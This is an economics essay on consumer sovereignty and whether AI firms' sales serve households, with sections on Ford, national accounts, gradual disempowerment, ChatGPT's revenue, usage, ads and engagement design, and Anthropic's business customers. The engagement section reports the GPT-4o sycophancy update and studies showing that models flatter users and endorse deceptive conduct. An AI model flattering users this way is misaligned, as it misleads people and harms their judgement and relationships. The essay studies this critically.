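# Consumer sovereignty and corporate demand for AI: do firms still have to serve households?

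## The argument that firms must finally sell to people

Consumer sovereignty is the idea that consumers' choices about what to buy determine what an economy produces. Economists have used the phrase since the 1930s in disputes over planning, advertising and welfare payments. Firms buy much of the work that AI systems do, including code, reports, forecasts and customer service, and private individuals may never see the results. AI might therefore develop to suit companies' wishes. The consumer sovereignty argument answers that companies cannot indulge their own wishes for long, because they must sell either to households or to other companies that must sell in turn, and every such chain ends with a household. On this view, firms ask AI systems for things only because some person will eventually pay for what comes out.

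### Ford's chain of sales

Martin Ford (2013) gives the clearest statement of this chain in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think*. The economist Paul Krugman had suggested that smart machines could make a society ever richer while all the gains went to the people who owned the robots. Ford thought such a society could not last. A business, he reasoned, buys inputs in order to make something else, and if nobody wants what it makes, it shuts down and stops buying. It may sell to another business, but the chain of sales must end with a person or a government buying the thing "just because they want it or need it". A robot in a car factory uses electricity and spare parts, but it doesn't buy cars, and the factory will stop running it if people stop buying them.

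To turn this into a defence of corporate demand for AI, one needs five premises:

1. Firms live on sales.
2. Every chain of sales between firms ends with a final buyer.
3. Final buyers are mainly households.
4. Households in general have money to spend.
5. They buy what serves them.

Conclusion: what firms ask for, from AI systems as from any other supplier, follows what serves households in general.

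Ford relied on premises 1 and 2 and on most of premise 3, though he also counted governments as final buyers and doubted that they could sustain demand in the long run. He expected premise 4 to fail because, as machines took over jobs, most consumers would lose the income that drives demand, and growth would stall. His remedy was a guaranteed minimum income funded by taxes on the robots' owners. Firms that lose their customers will fail, but their failure does not restore the customers' income. The same premises can therefore support either reassurance or alarm, depending on whether something else maintains that income.

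Premise 1 fails when a firm can pay its bills with money from sources other than sales, such as investors, loans or subsidies. The firm then answers to its funders for as long as they keep paying. Premise 2 would fail completely if machines could keep producing for other machines in a closed loop. A milder and much more common failure occurs when the chain's final buyer is years away and so far exists only in a forecast. Premise 3 fails when governments, foreign customers or investing firms take over a large share of final purchases, so the chain ends with one of them instead of a household.

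Premise 4 fails if households lose their income. It also fails if most income goes to a few people, because total sales may then hold up while fewer people influence what firms sell. Premise 5 fails when people buy things that harm them because of addiction, ignorance, or a want that the seller created. The firm then supplies what its customers choose but leaves them worse off.

None of these failures has to be total to weaken the conclusion. Much of the argument depends on claims qualified by "mainly" and "in general", and the less those claims hold, the weaker the conclusion is.

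The Mises Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Consumer Sovereignty*, an opinion piece from a free-market research organisation, gives a present-day version of the argument that leaves most of this out. It argues that firms are racing to adopt AI because it helps them keep up with consumers' changing preferences, and that the technology therefore gives consumers more power. This is a fair point about premise 1, since a retailer that predicts demand better will waste less and stock more of what people buy. But the evidence is thin. The piece cites a 2023 poll in which 73% of consumers saw potential for an impact on customer experience, which doesn't show whether the impact would be good. It also doesn't discuss where consumers' money comes from.

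### Voting with unequal purses

The idea behind the chain goes back at least to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production", and that the producer's interest deserves attention only as far as it promotes the consumer's. The English economist William Harold Hutt gave the idea its modern name in *Economists and the Public* (1936), though he was never sure he had coined it. He defined consumers as sovereign so long as they have not, as citizens, handed over to political institutions the power they hold through their "power to demand (or refrain from demanding)". In 1940 he restated this as the control that free individuals, in choosing their ends, have over "the custodians of the community's resources", meaning whoever holds the land, machines and skills.

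Hutt defined consumer sovereignty as a power, but he did not claim that everyone has the same amount of it. He also contrasted it with the power of the state. This fits awkwardly with Ford's chain, because an army's order for software ends the chain without involving a consumer in Hutt's sense.

Mid-century textbooks taught the idea by comparing spending to voting. Each purchase is a vote for a product, and firms shift resources from products that sell poorly to those that sell well. This works better than an election in one respect, because a minority with unusual tastes can still get what it wants if it pays, whereas supporters of a losing candidate have to live with the winner. But some buyers have far more money, and therefore far more votes, than others.

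Suppose one household spends $180,000 a year and its neighbour spends $20,000. If spending counts as voting, the first household has nine times as many votes as the second. Now suppose a dentist has one free hour. The richer household would pay $300 for teeth whitening, while someone in the poorer household has an abscess and can pay at most $80. A dentist who depends on sales will do the whitening and leave the abscess untreated, and an AI system told to fill the diary as profitably as possible will make the same choice. All five premises hold for this sale: the dentist depends on sales, the buyer is a household, it has money, it wants the whitening, and it is glad to have it.

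Serving buyers is therefore different from serving people's needs, and the gap widens as incomes become more unequal. If the poorer household lost all its income, the dentist would have about as many appointments as before, and the practice's accounts would not show the loss. A commenter on Ford's post made a similar point, that England in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had a booming market in consumer goods that most of the population could not afford. The commenter gave no figures, but the objection is serious. It suggests that firms can do without mass purchasing power for longer than Ford believed. That would weaken the reassuring argument by removing the slump that was supposed to bring firms back to ordinary customers.

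Economists also use "consumer sovereignty" to mean that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. This is premise 5, and it has some experimental support. Joel Waldfogel (2005) found that people valued their own purchases about 18% more than gifts from friends and family. Jesse Cunha (2014) compared cash aid with food aid for poor villagers in Mexico and found no sign that the cash led people to buy unhealthy products. Both results favour the buyer's judgement over somebody else's. They are weaker evidence that what people buy is good for them, which premise 5 requires.

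### Final buyers in the national accounts

Premises 2 and 3 depend on the term "final buyer", which official statisticians use differently from Ford. For example, a farmer sells the wheat for a loaf of bread to a miller for 80 cents. The miller sells the flour to a bakery for $1.50, and an AI company charges the bakery 10 cents a loaf for software that predicts how much each shop will sell. A household then buys the loaf for $4. These sales total $6.40, but the economy has produced only $4 worth of bread. The wheat, flour and forecast are intermediate sales because the buyer uses each one up in making its own product. The household's purchase is the final sale. Under the official definition, reproduced by the data aggregator DatasetIQ (2026), gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what the economy produces minus the value of what it uses up in production, so the loaf adds $4 to GDP.

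The bakery's demand for the forecast is a derived demand because it depends on someone wanting bread. If households gave up bread, the bakery would soon stop ordering flour and forecasts. The chain argument is right about intermediate sales to a business like this one.

When the bakery buys an oven, statisticians record the purchase as investment, because an oven lasts for years and is not used up in making any one batch. Investment in this sense means spending on long-lived means of production, such as buildings, chips and software, and does not include buying shares. It is part of final demand, along with household consumption, government purchases and net exports (exports minus imports), and these four parts add up to GDP. In its summaries, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), which compiles the American national accounts, calls household consumption "consumer spending" and counts public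 investment, such as a new road, under "government spending".

In the United States, private investment made up 17.7% of GDP in 2025 and government purchases 17.1%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026). Household consumption made up 67.8% in the first quarter of 2024, according to the Bureau's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2024), and the share has moved little since. The dollar amounts in the Bureau's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) and *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) are consistent with this. In the second half of 2025, households spent almost 3.9 times as much as private investors did, which puts household consumption at roughly 68 to 69% of GDP. The three shares sum to more than 100% because the United States imports more than it exports, so net exports are negative.

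Premise 3 holds on these figures, since about a third of GDP goes to buyers other than households. Ford would not count investing firms among the final buyers, because he treats everything a business buys as an input and holds that only people and governments create final demand. That excludes about $5.7 trillion of investment a year, at the rate the Bureau of Economic Analysis reported for the second quarter of 2026. He could answer that a bakery buys its oven to sell bread, so investment is also derived demand, only slower. That seems right for a single oven, but for a whole economy it depends on forecasts coming true. Firms can spend for years on capacity whose customers never arrive, and in the meantime the companies that supply the equipment have other firms as their customers. Ford's argument is about the long run and may describe any particular year rather badly.

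The balance between the parts of GDP also shifts. From the third quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, private investment rose by about 5.5% in current dollars and household consumption by about 4.6%, though the two series come from releases two months apart, so the gap is only approximate. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) listed investment, consumer spending and government spending as the sources of growth in the third quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% after inflation.

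Consumption's share of GDP is a poor measure of how well an economy serves households. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) shows that consumption rose from 74% of American GDP in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, during the worst years of the Depression. Households were buying less, but investment had fallen further. By 1941, as the country armed for war, the share had dropped to 62.7%. Judging whether firms are serving people therefore requires looking at what households can afford as well as their share of GDP.

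### If people stop earning

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from nearly the same figures as the reassuring argument but reach the opposite conclusion. They put American consumer spending at around 70% of GDP. They also cite the labour share, the part of national income earned from work rather than ownership, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. Together, these figures describe an economy in which people mostly produce things for other people.

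Their example is a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can count on finding one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all do their part, mostly out of self-interest. She has money to spend mainly because she also does useful work, so her influence over the coffee shop as a buyer depends on some other firm's need for her as a worker. If AI labour replaces human labour, they write, then by default "money will cease to mainly flow to workers", in which case premise 4 fails.

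Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could bring this about even though two centuries of machinery did not. In their account, earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, which left people free to move into more complex work. AI could compete across nearly all cognitive tasks at once, including those that displaced workers would move into. They expect competition to push firms to replace people, since a company that kept slower and more expensive human staff would lose ground to one that did not. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems carry few comparable costs. The best evidence against this forecast is the long stability of the labour share, though how much that evidence counts depends on whether AI differs in kind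 from earlier machines.

Even if the forecast is right, household spending need not fall as far as wages, because people also live on property income, pensions and benefits. How much they buy depends on their propensity to consume, which is the share of any extra income that they spend on consumption. In an invented example, national income is 100, workers spend 90% of their pay, and owners spend 40% of their property income. If labour's share of income is 60%, workers consume 54 and owners 16, for a total of 70, which is close to the American figure. If labour's share halves to 30%, total consumption falls to 55. If there is no labour income at all, owners still consume 40.

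The sum leaves out taxes and benefits and holds total income fixed at 100, the assumption Ford disputed. If consumption drops from 70 to 55, another part of final demand has to rise by 15, or firms will cut production. Either outcome counts against the reassuring argument, because firms would either carry on by selling to other buyers or fail along with their customers. Premise 4 would hold if former wage earners had another source of income, through wide ownership of capital or through redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues allow that either could happen, but the chain of sales doesn't guarantee it.

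They distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power, and may even grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. If output rises from 100 to 1,000 and household consumption from 70 to 140, households can buy twice as much as before, but the share of production they direct falls from 70% to 14%. The rest might go into computing infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though measured output is high. Prices would rise as AI systems and their operators bid for the land, energy and raw materials that people need. If household spending doubles while the prices of food, power and housing triple, people can buy only two thirds of what they could before. Suppliers might also stop maintaining the infrastructure that human life depends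 on once other customers paid better.

A defender of consumer sovereignty can object that people who consume twice as much as before have little to complain about, even if their share of the economy falls. The paper's answer is that humanity would still have given up the ability to direct its resources to the ends it chooses, which one can accept or reject as a matter of values. Whether a falling share can lead to a falling standard of living is easier to argue about on evidence, because it depends on whether production for other buyers competes with households for scarce inputs.

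Another objection is that an AI system today belongs to a company, and the company has owners, so whatever the system spends, it spends on some person's behalf. On that view, the danger is the familiar one of wealth becoming concentrated among fewer people, which the dentist's diary illustrates. Kulveit and colleagues take that danger seriously but think it is not the only one. In their account, firms would also hand decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment to systems that work too fast and at too large a scale for owners to follow, and consumers would rely on AI recommendations for what to buy. People might then formally own firms without controlling them. This could weaken consumers' position even if their incomes held up.

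The paper also contains a simplified model, drawing on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the fraction of tasks that machines cannot do shrinks to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The wage curve is an illustration and has no dates. If its shape is right, pay could rise for several years before premise 4 fails, so good wage figures today would not show that the premise will hold.

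## ChatGPT: an AI product sold directly to households

ChatGPT subscriptions sold to individuals should be the easiest case for the consumer sovereignty argument, although most people who use ChatGPT never buy one, and about half of OpenAI's revenue comes from other sources. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sells these subscriptions directly, so the chain of sales has only one link. Someone who pays $20 a month for help with letters, recipes and homework is the user, the payer and the person who stands to gain from the answers, and she can cancel if the answers are bad. Premises 2 and 3 therefore hold almost by definition. The open question is premise 5, that people buy what serves them.

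### Users, payers and revenue

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. It had reported 100 million in November 2023 and 400 million in February 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In December, OpenAI disclosed that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about one weekly user in twelve.

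The share of ChatGPT users who pay has grown faster than OpenAI expected. *ChatGPT likely to have 220 mn paying subscribers every week by 2030* (Business Standard, 2025) reports that about 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, paid in mid-2025, and that OpenAI expected the share to reach 8.5% by 2030. *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that it had already reached that share. The comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because the 35 million were individual subscribers, while the later figure of 100 million includes seats on business plans.

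OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said that half came from businesses and half from individuals. She also said that business revenue had doubled since the previous quarter and consumer revenue had grown by 20%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026). These figures are consistent with the $6.7 billion that Reuters reported for the second quarter. If consumers and businesses each paid $5 billion in the third quarter, then consumers paid about $4.2 billion in the second and businesses $2.5 billion.

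The consumer share of OpenAI's revenue is falling. In March the company said that businesses brought in a little over 40% of revenue and would bring in half by the end of the year. By early November its president, Greg Brockman, was saying that they brought in the majority, according to CNA's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*. The split also depends on whether revenue earned through cloud companies such as Amazon is counted. OpenAI leaves it out, and a source told Reuters that this explained why an estimate of nearly $70 billion a year had become one of nearly $50 billion. If the excluded $20 billion comes almost entirely from firms, which seems likely, individuals account for about 36% of the larger total.

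Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company began showing ads in February 2026, and in early December Friar put the business at $3 billion a year. This annualised figure scales one day's revenue up to a full year. The day was Cyber Monday, one of the busiest for American online shops, and Friar said she did not want to oversell the number, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*. Before the holidays the annualised rate was $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), or about 4% of a total near $50 billion.

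Some evidence suggests that customers can discipline OpenAI. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was $50 billion, the same as in September and nearly 20% below its forecast, mainly because a new model, GPT-6.2, had failed to lift sales. Portfolio's *Váratlan megtorpanás a ChatGPT fejlesztőjénél* (2026) reports this from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed insiders. Under Premise 1, a firm in this position will have to make something people like better. But the pressure on OpenAI is weaker than it would be on a bakery, because OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

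### What people ask it for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, provides the best evidence on what people do with ChatGPT. It uses a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, covering adults on the free and individual paid plans but not business accounts. A language model sorted each message by topic and purpose so that no researcher had to read it, and the team checked the sorting against human judgements on a small public set of chatbot conversations.

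The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Most of the change came from existing users, who shifted towards private matters over time. Three topics made up nearly 80% of conversations: practical guidance (such as tutoring, how-to advice and exercise plans), seeking information, and writing. Programming accounted for about 4%. According to the United Nations University's summary, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play 0.4%. In two thirds of writing requests, people wanted ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise a text they already had.

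This modestly supports premise 5. People wanted to learn fractions, fix a boiler and write a decent letter of complaint long before chatbots existed, so a product that helps them do so serves a purpose they already had. The Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* also reports that growth was fastest in poorer countries and that people under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. The users are therefore not mainly well-paid professionals.

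The study counts messages, however, which show only that people asked. The researchers also estimated satisfaction by having a model judge from the user's next message whether the user liked the answer. Estimated satisfaction was highest for personal and reflective conversations and lower for technical help. A user can test a spreadsheet formula within a minute but may never find out whether she was right to quarrel with her sister, so high satisfaction with personal conversations is weak evidence that the advice was good.

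The blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) notes that many of the co-authors work for OpenAI, which is how they got access to the data. The sample ends before OpenAI introduced advertising and before it launched dots, the always-on assistants announced in September 2026, so the mix of uses may have changed.

### What free users would give up

Most users pay nothing, so their spending is not a measure of what ChatGPT is worth to them. Economists measure the benefit to users with consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a person and what she pays for it. If a month of ChatGPT is worth $50 to a subscriber who pays $20, her surplus is $30. Someone on the free plan who values it at $50 has a surplus of $50.

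Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, used choice experiments to estimate this surplus for American users of generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. The researchers ask each person to choose between keeping a service for a month and giving it up for a sum of money, which varies from person to person. Few people will accept $5 and most will accept $500, and the shares who accept each amount trace out a demand curve. In an earlier study of Facebook and other free services, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) carried out some of the choices for real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

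Users wanted $98 on average to go without generative AI for a month. Over twelve months and about 82 million American users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024. The main developers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year. On these figures, households got far more value from the technology than they paid for, and almost none of it appeared in GDP, because GDP doesn't count the value of free answers.

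That is good for households but a problem for the chain argument. If firms depend on sales, they respond to the value that customers pay for, and a free user's $98 of consumer surplus brings OpenAI no revenue directly. To turn some of it into revenue, the company has to either persuade the user to subscribe or sell her attention to someone else.

The estimate also has limits as a measure of welfare. An average of $98 could mean that most users would accept $20 to give up the tools while a few, perhaps people who need them for their jobs, would want several hundred. Richer people tend to want more money to give something up, so differences in wealth affect this measure too, as they did with the dentist's patients. The experiment also measures what each person would want for giving up the tools while everyone else keeps using them. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets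 Become Collective Traps*, found that American students would want $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. A student who uses ChatGPT because her classmates do could be in the same position, though that experiment did not cover chatbots.

People can also be wrong about what a service does for them. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen American Facebook users about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A choice experiment would count four weeks without Facebook as a loss worth up to $100 to each of them. But the people who left reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended. Facebook is a different product, but the result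 means that a large surplus in Collis and Brynjolfsson's sense shows that people would choose to keep generative AI without showing how much better off it makes them.

### Wants that producers create

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave one reason why people might want something that does little for them. Food does a hungry person good, and a firm that grows more of it deserves credit. But in a rich country, Galbraith thought, "wants are increasingly created by the process by which they are satisfied". Firms make a product and also pay for the advertising that makes people want it, and neighbours who own one make others want it too. He called this the dependence effect. If production creates the wants it satisfies, a larger output need not leave anyone better off than a smaller output with fewer wants, and consumers' choices no longer give firms independent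 guidance on what to make.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 with *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He agreed that people would not have most of their wants if nobody produced the goods, but denied that this made the wants unimportant. He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn to want nearly everything by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody would want novels if no one had written any, but few would conclude from this that novels are worthless. Hayek also accepted that producers try to shape tastes, but he argued that each producer is only one influence among many, including rival producers, and that none can determine what people will want.

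For ChatGPT itself, Hayek's argument is stronger than Galbraith's. Nobody wanted a chatbot subscription before November 2022, so by Galbraith's standard OpenAI created the want. But the usage study suggests that people mostly use ChatGPT for things they already wanted to do. They could also have heard about it from friends and stopped using it if it didn't help, which is how Hayek thought people acquire their tastes.

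Hayek's reply shows that a want can come from outside and still be a person's own, but it doesn't settle which outside influences undermine a choice, as a lie about what a product contains plainly does. One way to tell is to ask whether the person would still want the thing after learning how she came to want it. A reader who learns that a teacher's enthusiasm gave her a taste for Jane Austen will probably keep reading, but someone who learns that her adviser took a commission may want her money back. This test is more demanding than Hayek's and less sweeping than Galbraith's, and it suits advertising in a chatbot, where the same company is both the adviser and the seller of advertising.

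### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI shows ads only to users on the free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription. By October 2026, it had extended ads to 89 countries, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and Pakistan, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Advertisers pay to reach these users, who pay little or nothing for ChatGPT.

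Advertising brings back the longer chain of sales. A shoe company buys an ad to sell shoes, so the ad is an intermediate sale, and households eventually pay for it through the price of the shoes. Premise 2 therefore still holds. But because the household is buying shoes, OpenAI can learn from the purchase that the ad worked and very little about whether the answer above it was good. Free users can punish bad answers only by leaving, in which case OpenAI loses the ad revenue their attention would have earned.

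Advertisers may not pay much for a free user's attention. Almost 90% of users live outside the United States and Canada, and advertisers pay far less to reach them, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. The article gives the example of the image-sharing site Pinterest, which earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. At that ratio, one American user brings in as much advertising revenue as about 36 users abroad. If spending is a vote, advertising gives free users votes in proportion to what advertisers expect them to spend on other things.

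It is unclear whether the ads create wants in Galbraith's sense, and so far even the evidence that they have much effect is mixed. The price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks, according to *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026). In August advertising agencies complained that they were not seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). The price may have fallen because OpenAI had more ad space to sell, so the drop doesn't prove that the ads fail. OpenAI cites early trials in which brands such as WeightWatchers won customers at lower cost, many of them new to the brand. Hayek could say that WeightWatchers' new customers already wanted to lose weight and learned of one way to try. Galbraith would ask why they wanted to lose weight, which the trials don't show.

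OpenAI says it labels ads, keeps them separate from the chatbot's answers and does not let them influence those answers. It also says it keeps ads out of conversations in which the user is emotionally vulnerable, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. Outside firms are testing checks on where the ads appear. These checks are useful, but they cannot show that the answers are independent of advertisers.

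*GenAI Advertising* (Brian Jay Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows why the separation matters. In its experiment, 179 people used a chatbot that either contained no ads, worked personalised product recommendations into its answers without saying so, or did the same with a label. People had trouble noticing the ads, and they rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they knew about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive. At least for many of the participants, these wants fail the test of learning where they came from. OpenAI's present design differs from the one tested, and if OpenAI keeps to its stated rules, the result is a warning about a practice it has avoided.

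Dots make the rules harder to keep. A dot looks for ways to help without being asked. Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on dots, told reporters that his dot had learned which playgrounds suit his two-year-old son and now suggests a family outing every Sunday. A dot can also buy things for American subscribers, who must confirm each payment. OpenAI does not currently show ads in dots or use what they learn to target ads, but it has not ruled out placing ads there, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant*. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst quoted in the article, thinks OpenAI should have to disclose the incentives behind any ad that an agent sees.

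Hayek's reply would be weaker in that situation. He relied on the number of competing influences to prevent any one producer from determining what people want. When an assistant reads the reviews, compares the prices and recommends a single pair of shoes, the user misses most of those influences. She still confirms the payment, but she chooses only from what the assistant shows her. If advertisers could pay to be recommended, her purchase would be poor evidence of what she would have chosen for herself.

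### Design for engagement

A company can also shape wants through the product itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account of a case where this went wrong. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and it thought this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

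This is a problem for premise 5 because the company had consulted its customers. The buttons and the trials are about as direct a form of consumer choice as a firm can build, and their results favoured the worse product. Public complaints exposed the mistake, along with staff who thought that pleasing users was not the same as helping them.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found the same gap under controlled conditions. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, the researchers then compared flattering and less flattering advice about personal conflicts. People who got the more flattering advice were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up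 with the other person. They also rated the advice higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use the model again. A firm that follows its customers' ratings and return visits would therefore supply more flattery. The experiments measured what people intended to do soon afterwards, so they don't show how many failed to reconcile.

How often this matters in ordinary use is uncertain. Flattery does little harm when someone asks for a recipe, and only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships. But people were sending roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so that share amounts to nearly 50 million a day. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) found that people who used ChatGPT more each day were also lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused heavier use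 as well as resulted from it.

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and it introduced reminders to take a break. But Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had set staff a target of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Subscriptions give OpenAI some reason to make ChatGPT useful, since subscribers who get little done may cancel, though flattery can also keep them paying. Advertising adds a reason to increase the time people spend, because each additional conversation is another chance to show an ad.

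An experiment like the one on Facebook would test premise 5 for ChatGPT more directly than ratings, renewals or surplus can. Researchers would pay a random group of users to go without ChatGPT for a month, then compare their well-being, work and relationships with those of users who kept it. If the people who gave it up did worse, that would strongly support the premise. If they did no worse and still wanted $98 to give it up again, the premise would be doubtful even for the AI product households buy most directly.

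## Anthropic: an AI developer that sells mainly to other firms

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, earns most of its money from companies that use its Claude models in their own work. Those companies serve patients, shoppers and borrowers, most of whom never deal with Anthropic. If sales between firms cut the link between an AI developer and households, the damage should be easier to see at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which still gets about half of its revenue from individuals.

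### Revenue and where it comes from

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Its 2026 revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and $16.96 billion in the third, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Quarterly growth therefore slowed from nearly 150% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

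Analysts estimate that businesses provide roughly 80% of this revenue. The figure appears in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* and in a PitchBook (2026) assessment dated early June. Both came out before Anthropic published its accounts in October, ahead of selling shares to the public. Those accounts break down revenue by how customers pay. Pay-per-use sales make up the "substantial majority", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and subscriptions bring in most of the rest. Because a hobbyist can pay per use and a law firm can buy subscriptions, the accounts support the 80% estimate but don't confirm it.

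If the estimate still held in the third quarter, businesses paid Anthropic about $13.6 billion and OpenAI about $5 billion. Part of the gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic includes what it sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while OpenAI excludes revenue earned through cloud companies. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). They also put another firm between Anthropic and the customer, because the customer pays the cloud company, which keeps a fee and passes on the rest.

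Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, even though more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. If spending counts as a vote on what Claude should be good at, those five firms had about a quarter of the votes.

Premise 1, that firms depend on sales, fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, while OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its revenue. Anthropic still needs investors to fund its expansion, but its customers nearly cover its running costs, so losing them would hurt it immediately.

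### What firms use Claude for

The best public evidence on how people use Claude is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies in which AI classifiers sort conversations by task and purpose. The latest edition, from June 2026, examined the output of conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, an agent for office work (Anthropic, 2026). Work conversations most often ended in a document or report (20%), followed by an explanation (9%), an email draft (7%) and an analysis or summary (6%). Personal conversations made up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

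These figures describe the products that individuals use most. Firms rely more on the API, which lets a company's own software send requests to Claude, often without anyone typing. Anthropic found less personal use in the API than in the chat app. In the January edition, coding tasks were the most common use of Claude, and Anthropic reported that most API traffic was automated, meaning the customer's software handed Claude a whole task instead of working through it with the model.

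The Index counts only API traffic that reaches Anthropic directly, so it excludes what firms buy through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which is nearly half of revenue. Banks and hospitals that already keep their data with a cloud company may well buy Claude through that company, and their uses could differ from those of the start-ups that connect directly.

The June edition also reports that tasks from better-paid occupations use more tokens, the units of text by which Anthropic bills its pay-per-use customers. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. The pattern is noisy and comes from the chat app and Cowork. If it also holds for customers who pay per token, Anthropic earns more per task from better-paid work, which gives it a reason to improve Claude at those tasks first.

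For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American firms that use Claude. They collected about 300 uses, and in 55% of them the firm was doing more or better work than before, according to Inc. Russia. In 19% the firm had seen no clear benefit yet. All 58 firms were Anthropic's customers, so the sample excludes firms that had tried Claude and given it up. The interviewees reported the benefits themselves, with little financial data to support them.

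### Two customers and the people they serve

One of the 58 firms is a dental office that used to send late-night callers to voicemail and now has an AI agent answer them, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Anthropic sells to the office, which sells to the patient. American statisticians count the treatment as household consumption even when an insurer pays the bill. The caller probably gains too, because someone with a toothache at eleven at night would rather talk to an agent that can respond than leave a message.

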